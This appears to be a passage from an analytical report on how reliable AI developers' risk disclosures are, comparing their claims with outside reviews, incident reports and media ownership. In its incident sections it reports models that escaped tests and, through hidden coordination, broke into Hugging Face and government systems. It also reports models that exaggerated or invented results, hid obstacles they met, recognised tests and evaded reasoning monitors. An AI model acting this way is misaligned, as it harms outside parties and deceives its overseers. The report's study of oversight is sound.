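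The missing settings matter because different testers often get different scores. Where several organisations had tested the same model on the same benchmark, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of cases. Readers usually have no second result to compare, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

### Incidents and company filings

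Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their important risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They can face legal liability for misleading statements there, so the filings might be franker than a company blog. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested this in November by comparing 18,229 filings from 328 companies with 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. Two Claude models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages from the filings into 24 types of risk, and a human coder who checked samples mostly agreed with them.

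For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had made filings both before and after. In half of these cases, neither the filings in force beforehand nor the next one mentioned that type of risk. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false information and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, and the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, did mention that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet's filings mentioned no risk of that type.

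Counting even half of the incidents as disclosed is generous, because a general sentence about inaccurate AI output was enough to qualify. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Disclosure has improved, though, with the share of incidents whose risk type was never disclosed falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

The companies in this study differ a lot from frontier developers. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents, and most of Tesla's involve driver assistance. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, but OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they were not filing with the SEC in the period studied. OpenAI's absence is a large gap, since the databases link it to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

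The filings also have a narrower purpose than a system card. A company has to tell investors what could cost them money, and harm to a Turkish newspaper may cost Alphabet almost nothing, so the 2% figure can't be used to estimate how often system cards leave out harms to society. A smaller company that depends entirely on AI might have to disclose an incident that Alphabet could treat as trivial.

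### Reasons for an omission

These counts can't show why something is missing. A developer may be hiding a bad result, protecting a detail that would help attackers, saving money, or not interested in the subject. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed ten people involved in developing models and heard several of these explanations. One said of environmental reporting that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". Interviewees also complained that many social impacts have no good tests, which take a very long time to design, and that some suppliers of computing power won't reveal where their data centres are, which makes emissions hard to calculate.

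Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that developers concentrate on risks that the law covers, affect sales, or are easy to identify in a single answer. Addiction is harder to test for than an insult because it develops over months of conversations. They also suspect that academic researchers follow the industry's lead. They present these explanations as their own impressions, but if they are right, gaps could arise without anyone intending them.

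Comparisons can rule out some explanations for an omission. If a developer used to report something and then stopped, it knew how to measure it, although the measurement may have become more expensive or more sensitive. If university researchers neglect the same subject, commercial secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Failed attempts are especially hard for outsiders to find. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several important accounts. They know of no published research by Facebook on measures that did not work. Without the company's internal records, nobody could tell whether the ban was its first attempt or the first that succeeded, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the second is more likely.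 When an AI developer describes one successful safeguard in a system card, readers likewise cannot tell whether earlier attempts failed.

### Reading a risk report for gaps

Some kinds of selective reporting do leave traces. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good document on which to try looking for them.

The easiest check is to compare a report's conclusion with the previous report's. The rise in Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment counts somewhat against selective reporting, because a company that published only good news would have had little reason to announce it. The next check is to look in the new report for each test in the earlier one. A test that has disappeared without explanation is a warning sign. Readers of Meta's latest release report could have noticed within minutes that the details about bias had gone, but only by comparing it with an older one.

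Any count of bad behaviour should come with the total it was drawn from and a description of the search. Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests shows why. In the second, larger search, Claude reviewed only the transcripts that an automated scan had flagged, less than 2% of the total. The conclusion that the rest contained nothing as severe depends on the scan, so a careful reader would want to know how often the scan misses incidents that testers have planted. The same question applies to any risk report that relies on monitoring.

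Test scores need similar care. Reuel, Chim and colleagues cite a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The figure is actually the accuracy on one part of a smaller test called MATH-500. A statement in a risk report that a model failed at a dangerous task may likewise cover only part of the task. To interpret such a statement, a reader needs to know how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. For tests in which a model acts as an agent, Reuel, Chim and colleagues also looked for the test's plan and limits, which were missing from every such result in their database.

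A company may also judge good and bad news by different standards. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues found an example in Meta's research on Facebook. In a study of the platform's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results that chance alone would produce up to one time in ten. Meta's later work with academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter standard. It found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, which would have been statistically significant under the looser standard but was not under the stricter one. Researchers normally use a stricter standard when they test many outcomes at once, so the difference may not have been deliberate. An AI developer would be applying different standards in a risk report if it treated one reassuring test as proof of safety but called for more research after one alarming test.

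Readers also need to know who checked each part. METR reviewed only two sections of Anthropic's report, so its opinion doesn't cover possible omissions in the others. Anthropic made Claude, so Claude's review is not an outside check.

All of these checks work only if the missing material has left some trace. Even the employees who receive the unredacted text may not know about an alarming test that was never mentioned in the draft.

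### Ties that research papers do not mention

Readers who distrust developers may turn to university researchers instead, but some of those researchers have worked with or taken money from technology companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It uses public records to check whether Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had employed, funded or written papers with any of the 1,210 authors. It counts only ties from the previous three to five years, the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules.

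Of the 295 papers, 49% had such a tie, but only 20% mentioned one anywhere, even if we count a company listed as an author's affiliation. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

Many of these authors probably weren't trying to hide anything. Having written one paper with a Microsoft employee counted as a tie, even if the new paper was about Twitter, and a researcher might not think of that as a conflict of interest. But the true share of papers with ties could be well above 49%, because public records are incomplete. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared them with the CVs of the journals' academic editors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

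Most authors had no company ties. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support and collaboration, and people who published often in these journals were more likely to have ties. Some people with ties were also editors who decided what others could publish. About a third of the papers handled by academic editors went to one with a recent tie, and none of the published papers disclosed the editor's tie.

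Ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation than in research on how the platforms work. This pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users, but it does not show that money changed anyone's conclusions, because companies may support people who were already studying users.

The closest equivalent for AI is a study of natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) used software to sort the author affiliations printed on papers in the field's main archive into companies and other institutions. Of 58,687 papers, 27.65% had at least one author at a company. The share stayed below a quarter between 2002 and 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024.

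Bosten and Kleinberg define any company affiliation listed on a paper as a conflict of interest, but readers can see these ties on the first page. Their method would miss a professor who has a company grant but lists only a university. Ties of this kind were common in the social media papers. The association that runs the field's main conferences did not require a conflict-of-interest statement, and Bosten and Kleinberg recommend adding one to the submission form. Neither study examined AI safety research separately, so the share of safety papers with hidden ties is unknown.

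In 2024, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) pointed out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the article did not list company positions held by five of the seventeen. Joelle Pineau was a vice president of AI research at Meta. Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded companies that new AI rules might affect. Casper and colleagues thought that a policymaker who knew this might read the article very differently.

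Casper and colleagues opposed the article's advice, so they had a reason to press the point. The ties also don't make the advice wrong. The article called for incident reporting and asked policymakers to look into transparency requirements, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to welcome. But a call for more evidence before regulation would suit many AI companies, and readers could not take that into account without knowing who had a stake in such a company.

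The only response Casper and colleagues record is a note added to the article in October 2024. It said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but it did not name the companies. When many of the same researchers published a journal article on the subject in July 2025, they listed outside positions, including Li's at World Labs and Stoica's at Databricks and Anyscale.

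## Developers' claims compared with outside checks and later events

A source's company ties or incentives to mislead don't determine whether its claims about AI are true. Outsiders or later events have tested some of the warnings, reassurances and promises developers have made. The value of each test depends on who did the checking and what the developer let them see.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fluent English. It released a small version and held back the full one, saying that people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Many researchers accused OpenAI of hype. It was still a nonprofit with nothing to sell, but it set up a profit-making arm in March and announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July, so a reputation for alarmingly powerful models was useful to it.

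OpenAI shared the model with a few university groups and released larger versions in stages. Cornell researchers found that people considered its articles fairly credible, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. In August, two computer science graduates released their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the original full model in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

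OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do but apparently wrong about how much harm would follow. The lack of misuse while OpenAI was withholding the model proves little, but nothing dramatic happened after the full release in November either. Machine-written text became widespread only years later, with much better models. The warning could be considered a false alarm about GPT-2 or an early warning about language models. OpenAI also said at the time that it was unsure whether withholding the model was the right decision, which most retellings leave out.

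### The espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. It attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. Publishing the report was partly against Anthropic's interest, because it showed hackers misusing its product, but the report also made the product look powerful and supported the company's case for regulation.

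Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other companies could use to look for the same attackers. Without those, they could not verify its claims about who was responsible and how much the AI had done. Some doubted that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, because the models they used themselves were much less capable. Anthropic's document, whose main point was how much the AI had done, also contained a large error that the company had to correct. It gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second, but the corrected version said thousands of requests, often several per second.

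Rankiteo's *Anthropic Breach Incident Score*, an automated summary of the incident, listed independent verification of the Chinese link as still pending. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems during tests, which makes it easier to believe Anthropic's claim that a model did most of the work in the 2025 campaign. They don't show who ran the campaign. Anthropic's account is also more credible because it reported that Claude exaggerated its successes and sometimes made up results, which a company merely trying to advertise Claude would probably have left out.

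### Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview was too good at cyberattacks for general release. This claim was easier to check because outsiders could test the model. The UK AI Security Institute found it clearly better than earlier models at simulated attacks. The test networks had no active defenders, so the institute could not say how the model would perform against a well-protected organisation.

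In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos on general software work to estimate its "time horizon", the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is so wide because METR had too few tasks hard enough to find the model's limit.

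These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable. They can't show that withholding it was necessary, which depends on how many attackers would have used it and how quickly defenders could have fixed their systems. In August, the institute reported unsanctioned actions by a later model, Claude Mythos 5, which give some further support. But the researchers had deliberately given that model internet access, and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

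By restricting the release, Anthropic also implied that it could limit access to a few trusted parties. That assurance held up less well. Before the end of April, *Unauthorized Users Accessed Claude Mythos, New Reports Suggest* (Alger, 2026) described reports that an unauthorised group might have gained access to the model.

### Anthropic's low-risk findings

Anthropic benefits more clearly from its findings of low risk than from its warnings. METR has reviewed these findings repeatedly, starting with the pilot report on sabotage in October 2025. For that review, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts and then asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review changed during this process. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, Anthropic sent METR a revised version three weeks after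 the original. Readers who see only the final version of such a report can't tell how much of its accuracy is due to the reviewer.

The best documented case is Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research was very low. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much about the level of risk. Finally, it objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

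METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

METR reached a similar verdict in October on the August report's section about misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If they are right, the reassurance will not last long, because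 the models' abilities are growing quickly.

METR's reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, but withholding them made its safeguards look better to the public than to METR.

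### How fast is "not yet by a factor of 2"?

METR had much closer access to Anthropic for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

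In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

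The public sentence may still be literally true. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of a standard capability index, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the factor fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and also calls this guess substantially uncertain.

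The wording matters because Anthropic had set its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at a factor of two. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's policy treats the threshold as met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Readers told "not yet" in August would have thought the threshold was still some way off, whereas "1.97, and plausibly more" would have led them to ask what the company planned to do next.

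METR thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

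It is unclear which answer would have suited Anthropic better. Crossing the threshold brings more outside scrutiny, and rapid acceleration was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. ABC News drew that contrast in its headline, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). But a company about to sell shares also benefits from appearing to make rapid progress. The understatement is therefore weaker evidence of self-interest than the survey error in February.

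Still, the problems METR found all made Anthropic look better. Anthropic counted a missing answer as a reassuring one, withheld unflattering examples of its monitoring and described 1.97 as "not yet". Staff who believed the conclusion could have made each of these choices without meaning to mislead. The pattern also partly reflects METR's job, because people who review an argument that risk is low look for reasons it might be higher, and might not notice or report a mistake that made Anthropic look worse than it was.

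### First accounts of incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their models, and within weeks both had to report that the incidents were worse than they had first said. OpenAI announced on July 21 that models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library for AI software. It then let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, work at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, describes agents coordinating a hack over several days through an unapproved shared message board.

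Shivam (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work independently, had found a way to communicate. The Standard's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* reports that nearly 700 agents coordinated the attack. OpenAI published its own technical report at about the same time, and METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. So OpenAI's July account was incomplete, but the company helped outsiders complete it.

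Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents also changed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traced them to a test environment, built by an outside company, that was mistakenly connected to the internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) instead blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to reach a goal. The fourth incident, which the first search had missed, emerged in September.

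Anthropic attributed the missed incident partly to its wish to disclose quickly, which is a fair excuse for a wrong count. A hurried search can miss cases but rarely produces false ones, so first counts will tend to be too low even if a company is completely honest. The letter to Congress is harder to excuse. Whether a break-in shows a fault in the model is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic gave legislators the judgement more favourable to itself before it had finished its analysis. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later walked the letter back and that Amodei agreed it "could have been handled better".

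Anthropic then signed an agreement for METR to investigate for an initial eight weeks. It promised wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

### Other checks on OpenAI and Google

From July 21 to August 11, two outsiders, one employed by METR and one by Redwood Research, looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by AI agents inside the company. They could read its code and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. As they explain in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), they found several weaknesses that were new to them and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. They examined the system as it stood on July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

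OpenAI told METR that it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) points out that METR has not checked this. The weaknesses were found independently, but the only evidence that they have been fixed is OpenAI's own statement.

An earlier check went better for OpenAI. Before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" about how it had trained and tested the model. METR reported in *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, though the review found many cases of cheating. The checklist is useful only if OpenAI answered it truthfully,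 so readers still have to trust the company, but about a smaller and more specific set of statements.

Google has made comparable reassurances with much less outside testing on record. FutureSearch notes that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached". That may well be right, but it is Google's judgement of its own model. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would operate outside human control during one month early in the year, so it can't confirm the claims on the Argon card.

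### Promises

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. The pledge helped OpenAI recruit researchers and look responsible. Ten months later, both the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

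Nobody outside OpenAI could have seen this happen, because the company did not publish how it divided its computing power. The wording of the commitment also left room for argument about whether the 20% was due evenly each year or could come at the end. The public found out only because people who left the company talked about it.

Other broken or delayed promises were easier to spot. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they manage their models' risks. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published a short one about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its promise. Google, which had labelled the first release experimental, replied that it was honouring its commitments. Elon Musk's xAI set itself a May 2025 deadline to finish its safety policy and missed it by about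 three months.

Developers have also changed their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. In the third version, from 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, included this change in a list of Anthropic's failings that Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin also listed the lack of binding rules, in a separate compliance document, about models used only inside the company.

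Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility and listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, such as delaying Mythos and supporting California's Senate Bill 53. He is right that a rule written in 2023 may not suit the models of 2026, and Anthropic made the change openly. But a promise to stop is valuable because it binds the company when stopping has become expensive. If the company can withdraw the promise at that point, the public should have given it little weight from the start.

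Developers also keep some promises, which attract less attention. Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and its second came out about six months after its first.

### How much credit an admission earns

OpenAI announced in November 2026 that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this, since few outsiders would have noticed if it had reported only the overall result. But the disclosure did the company little harm, because it also reported that extra instructions in Codex, its programming tool, substantially reduced the omissions, which might even have reassured customers.

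OpenAI also disclosed, less prominently in the system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This admission was more damaging, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it otherwise would, which gives readers a reason to discount the good results in the same document. A developer that only wanted to look candid could have chosen a more harmless admission.

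In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its automated safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months, and it raised an earlier risk rating as a result, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders could not easily have discovered the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz lists further errors from the same report. Anthropic had let its training process grade the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but is less useful for monitoring. It had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had once left agents with access to sensitive resources running without monitoring or restrictions.

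Admissions of incidents that affect other people deserve less credit, because the victims may disclose them first. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports one such admission from October. The owners of those websites might have found traces of the attempts themselves, and Hugging Face had its own evidence of the July break-in. In such cases, a developer may gain by publishing its own account early, as Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents illustrates.

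A developer that reports an eleven-month gap has shown that it will publish some bad news about itself, but also that it can miss a fault for that long. This is a reason to be more cautious about the faults it has not found. A reader may conclude from the admissions in the August report that Anthropic is honest, but they do not support the further conclusion that its models are safe.

### The record so far

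| Claim | What suited the developer | Who checked, and with what access | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2019: the full GPT-2 is too risky to release | Publicity from a warning | University groups with the model, then anyone | Ability confirmed, little misuse seen |
| Anthropic, 2025: AI did most of the work in an espionage campaign | Mixed | Critics with only the published report | Unconfirmed, but more plausible since 2026 |
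| Anthropic, April 2026: Mythos Preview is unusually capable | Mixed | UK AI Security Institute and METR, with the model | Supported, though the need to withhold it is a matter of judgement |
| Anthropic, February 2026: very low risk from automated research | Reassurance | METR, with some non-public material | METR agreed but found the evidence inadequate |
| Anthropic, August 2026: low risk from misalignment | Reassurance | METR, with the internal report only | METR agreed but found the argument inadequate |
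| Anthropic, August 2026: research not yet twice as fast | Mixed | METR, with more than eleven weeks inside | Understated |
| OpenAI, July 2026: first account of the Hugging Face incident | Reassurance | METR and Redwood Research, with six days on site | Incomplete |
| Anthropic, July 2026: a misconfiguration explains the break-ins | Reassurance | Anthropic itself, before METR's investigation | Revised to include faults in the models |
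| OpenAI, 2026: weaknesses in monitoring fixed | Reassurance | Nobody yet | Open |
| Google, 2026: Gemini 4 Argon below research thresholds | Reassurance | Google itself | Open |
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of computing power for alignment | Reputation | Journalists and former staff | Apparently broken |
| Google, 2024: openness about risk management | Reputation | Anyone, from public documents | Model card late, breach disputed |
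| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safety measures fall behind | Reputation | Anyone, from public documents | Withdrawn in 2026 |

Most of the 13 rows in this table are there because somebody objected to a claim, so the table can't show what percentage of developers' claims are accurate. A correct statement that nobody disputed, such as a routine test result that others later reproduced, would not have attracted enough attention to be included. Anthropic has the most rows largely because it publishes the most and has repeatedly given METR access. Google has made fewer claims that anyone could examine closely, so its shorter list of problems is not evidence that it is more reliable.

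The rows also measure different things. Anyone could see whether Google had published a model card. But the absence of a catastrophe since February can't confirm that the risk was very low, because even with a one-in-ten risk, there would usually have been no catastrophe. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a well-informed second opinion about a danger that neither can observe directly.

Most outside assessments come from one organisation, METR. It says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and let it use them without charge. METR has still published findings that embarrassed these companies, so this dependence has not silenced it. But a company that disliked a review could decline to arrange the next one, and readers would not see that one was missing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing*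 that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, and would gain from a larger role for auditors. They also concede that audits thorough enough to rule out significant deception by the company are not yet feasible.

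## Who decides what a developer's staff may publish

An employee who publishes a finding that embarrasses their company may lose their job, while METR can publish one and carry on with its other work. What the public learns from inside a company therefore depends partly on which managers have to approve it. The case with the most public documentation concerns a talk show, but much of the evidence about these approvals comes from anonymous sources or people who left on bad terms, and the companies rarely respond in detail.

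### OpenAI buys TBPN

TBPN is a live show about technology and business that runs for three hours every weekday, hosted by John Coogan and Jordi Hays, who used to run startups. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley's favourite tech talk show* (2026), it averaged about 70,000 viewers per episode, many of them founders, investors and executives. When OpenAI bought it in April 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told staff that TBPN would continue to "choose their guests, and make their own editorial decisions", and that the agreement explicitly protected this. The hosts also mentioned a clause about editorial integrity (Fortune, 2026), but neither side disclosed the terms, so outsiders can't tell what the clause covers or what would happen if OpenAI broke it.

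Other parts of Simo's memo, which OpenAI published, are in tension with that promise. TBPN joined OpenAI's strategy organisation, where it reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a former strategist in the Clinton administration. Simo also wanted to use the team's "comms and marketing instincts" outside the show. OpenAI had no chief communications officer at the time, and Fortune suggested that the hosts might help fill the role. A host could question an OpenAI executive on air and then help with the company's publicity, two jobs that a newspaper would normally keep separate.

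The sale also changed who pays for the show. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that TBPN was profitable, expected about $5 million from advertising in 2025 and hoped to triple that in 2026. The Next Web, citing the same newspaper, gives a 2026 forecast of more than $30 million. Sponsors included the New York Stock Exchange and Google's Gemini division, a direct competitor of OpenAI. The advertising business was to wind down under OpenAI. Advertisers can also put pressure on a show, but a profitable show with several sponsors can afford to lose one, whereas TBPN now depends on OpenAI for its funding.

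Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026) puts the reported price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Even $100 million would be 20 times the show's 2025 advertising revenue, a source of income OpenAI was giving up. OpenAI must have expected some other benefit, and the one Simo described was better communication.

Coogan defended the deal by telling viewers, "We can say whatever we want because we're live," and that the hosts did not need to run anything past anyone. That is a good answer to the worry that OpenAI would cut awkward passages before broadcast, but it doesn't address what OpenAI might do afterwards or what a host might avoid saying to stay on good terms. Altman wrote that he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI. He had invested in Coogan's first company, as Coogan told viewers on the day of the sale.

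In *OpenAI's TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing*, Hunt (2026) makes a broader case for company-owned media. He argues that "the ownership structure is irrelevant" if the owner is committed to editorial quality and hires people who know how to run a publication, because audiences care whether people they trust are still making something worth their time. Hunt is an executive at HubSpot, a software company that uses its several media brands to find customers. His argument is about perceived credibility, specifically whether the audience will stay. But viewers might stay with a show that had quietly stopped covering certain subjects, since they would have no easy way to notice.

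Critics thought OpenAI had obviously bought TBPN to counter critical coverage. The Decoder headlined its story *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*. In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026), the historian Margaret O'Mara compared TBPN to *Future*, a short-lived website that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched in 2021, and said that such outlets serve their owners' goals. The practice is much older than AI. In the 1950s, General Electric sponsored a radio and television series presented by Ronald Reagan. Axios questioned whether OpenAI's competitors would still agree to appear on TBPN.

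### TBPN's coverage since the sale

*Autonomous agents*, a December 2026 Columbia Journalism Review article about podcasts by and for people in the AI industry, gives the best description of what TBPN has done since. It says the hosts' analysis is close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation, and calls this "hardly surprising" given who owns the show. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hays told viewers that where there is fear, "there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem".

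That remark would have suited OpenAI, but one might expect a former founder to say the same to investors whoever owned the programme. The same article describes similar reactions on shows that OpenAI does not own. The venture capitalists who host *All-In* wondered whether an Anthropic researcher's public resignation was part of a "psyop" against the industry. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was more interested in how the agents at Hugging Face had communicated than in the legal questions. TBPN sounds typical of its genre, though a few quotations aren't enough to tell whether the sale influenced it.

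Nobody appears to have published a count of TBPN's coverage before and after April, though one would not be hard to make because the episodes are public. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their models in late July, so a researcher could compare how long the hosts spent on each incident, whom they invited and how hard they pressed their guests. OpenAI's incident was the bigger story, so the comparison would need a second show with no ties to either company as a baseline. A researcher could also count guests from Anthropic and Google before and after the sale. If there were fewer afterward, TBPN might have stopped inviting them or they might have stopped accepting, but in either case viewers would hear less from OpenAI's competitors.

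### Review of research papers

A developer's researchers may have results that nobody else has, and several have complained that managers make some results harder to publish than others.

In 2025, Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four anonymous sources who said OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One of the two, Tom Cunningham, left in September.

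OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope and that the team's "rigorous analysis" covered both benefits and disruption. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes an internal memo whose author denied wanting to avoid hard subjects. He or she argued that OpenAI is "not just a research institution" but also the company putting AI into the world, so people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes and "build the solutions".

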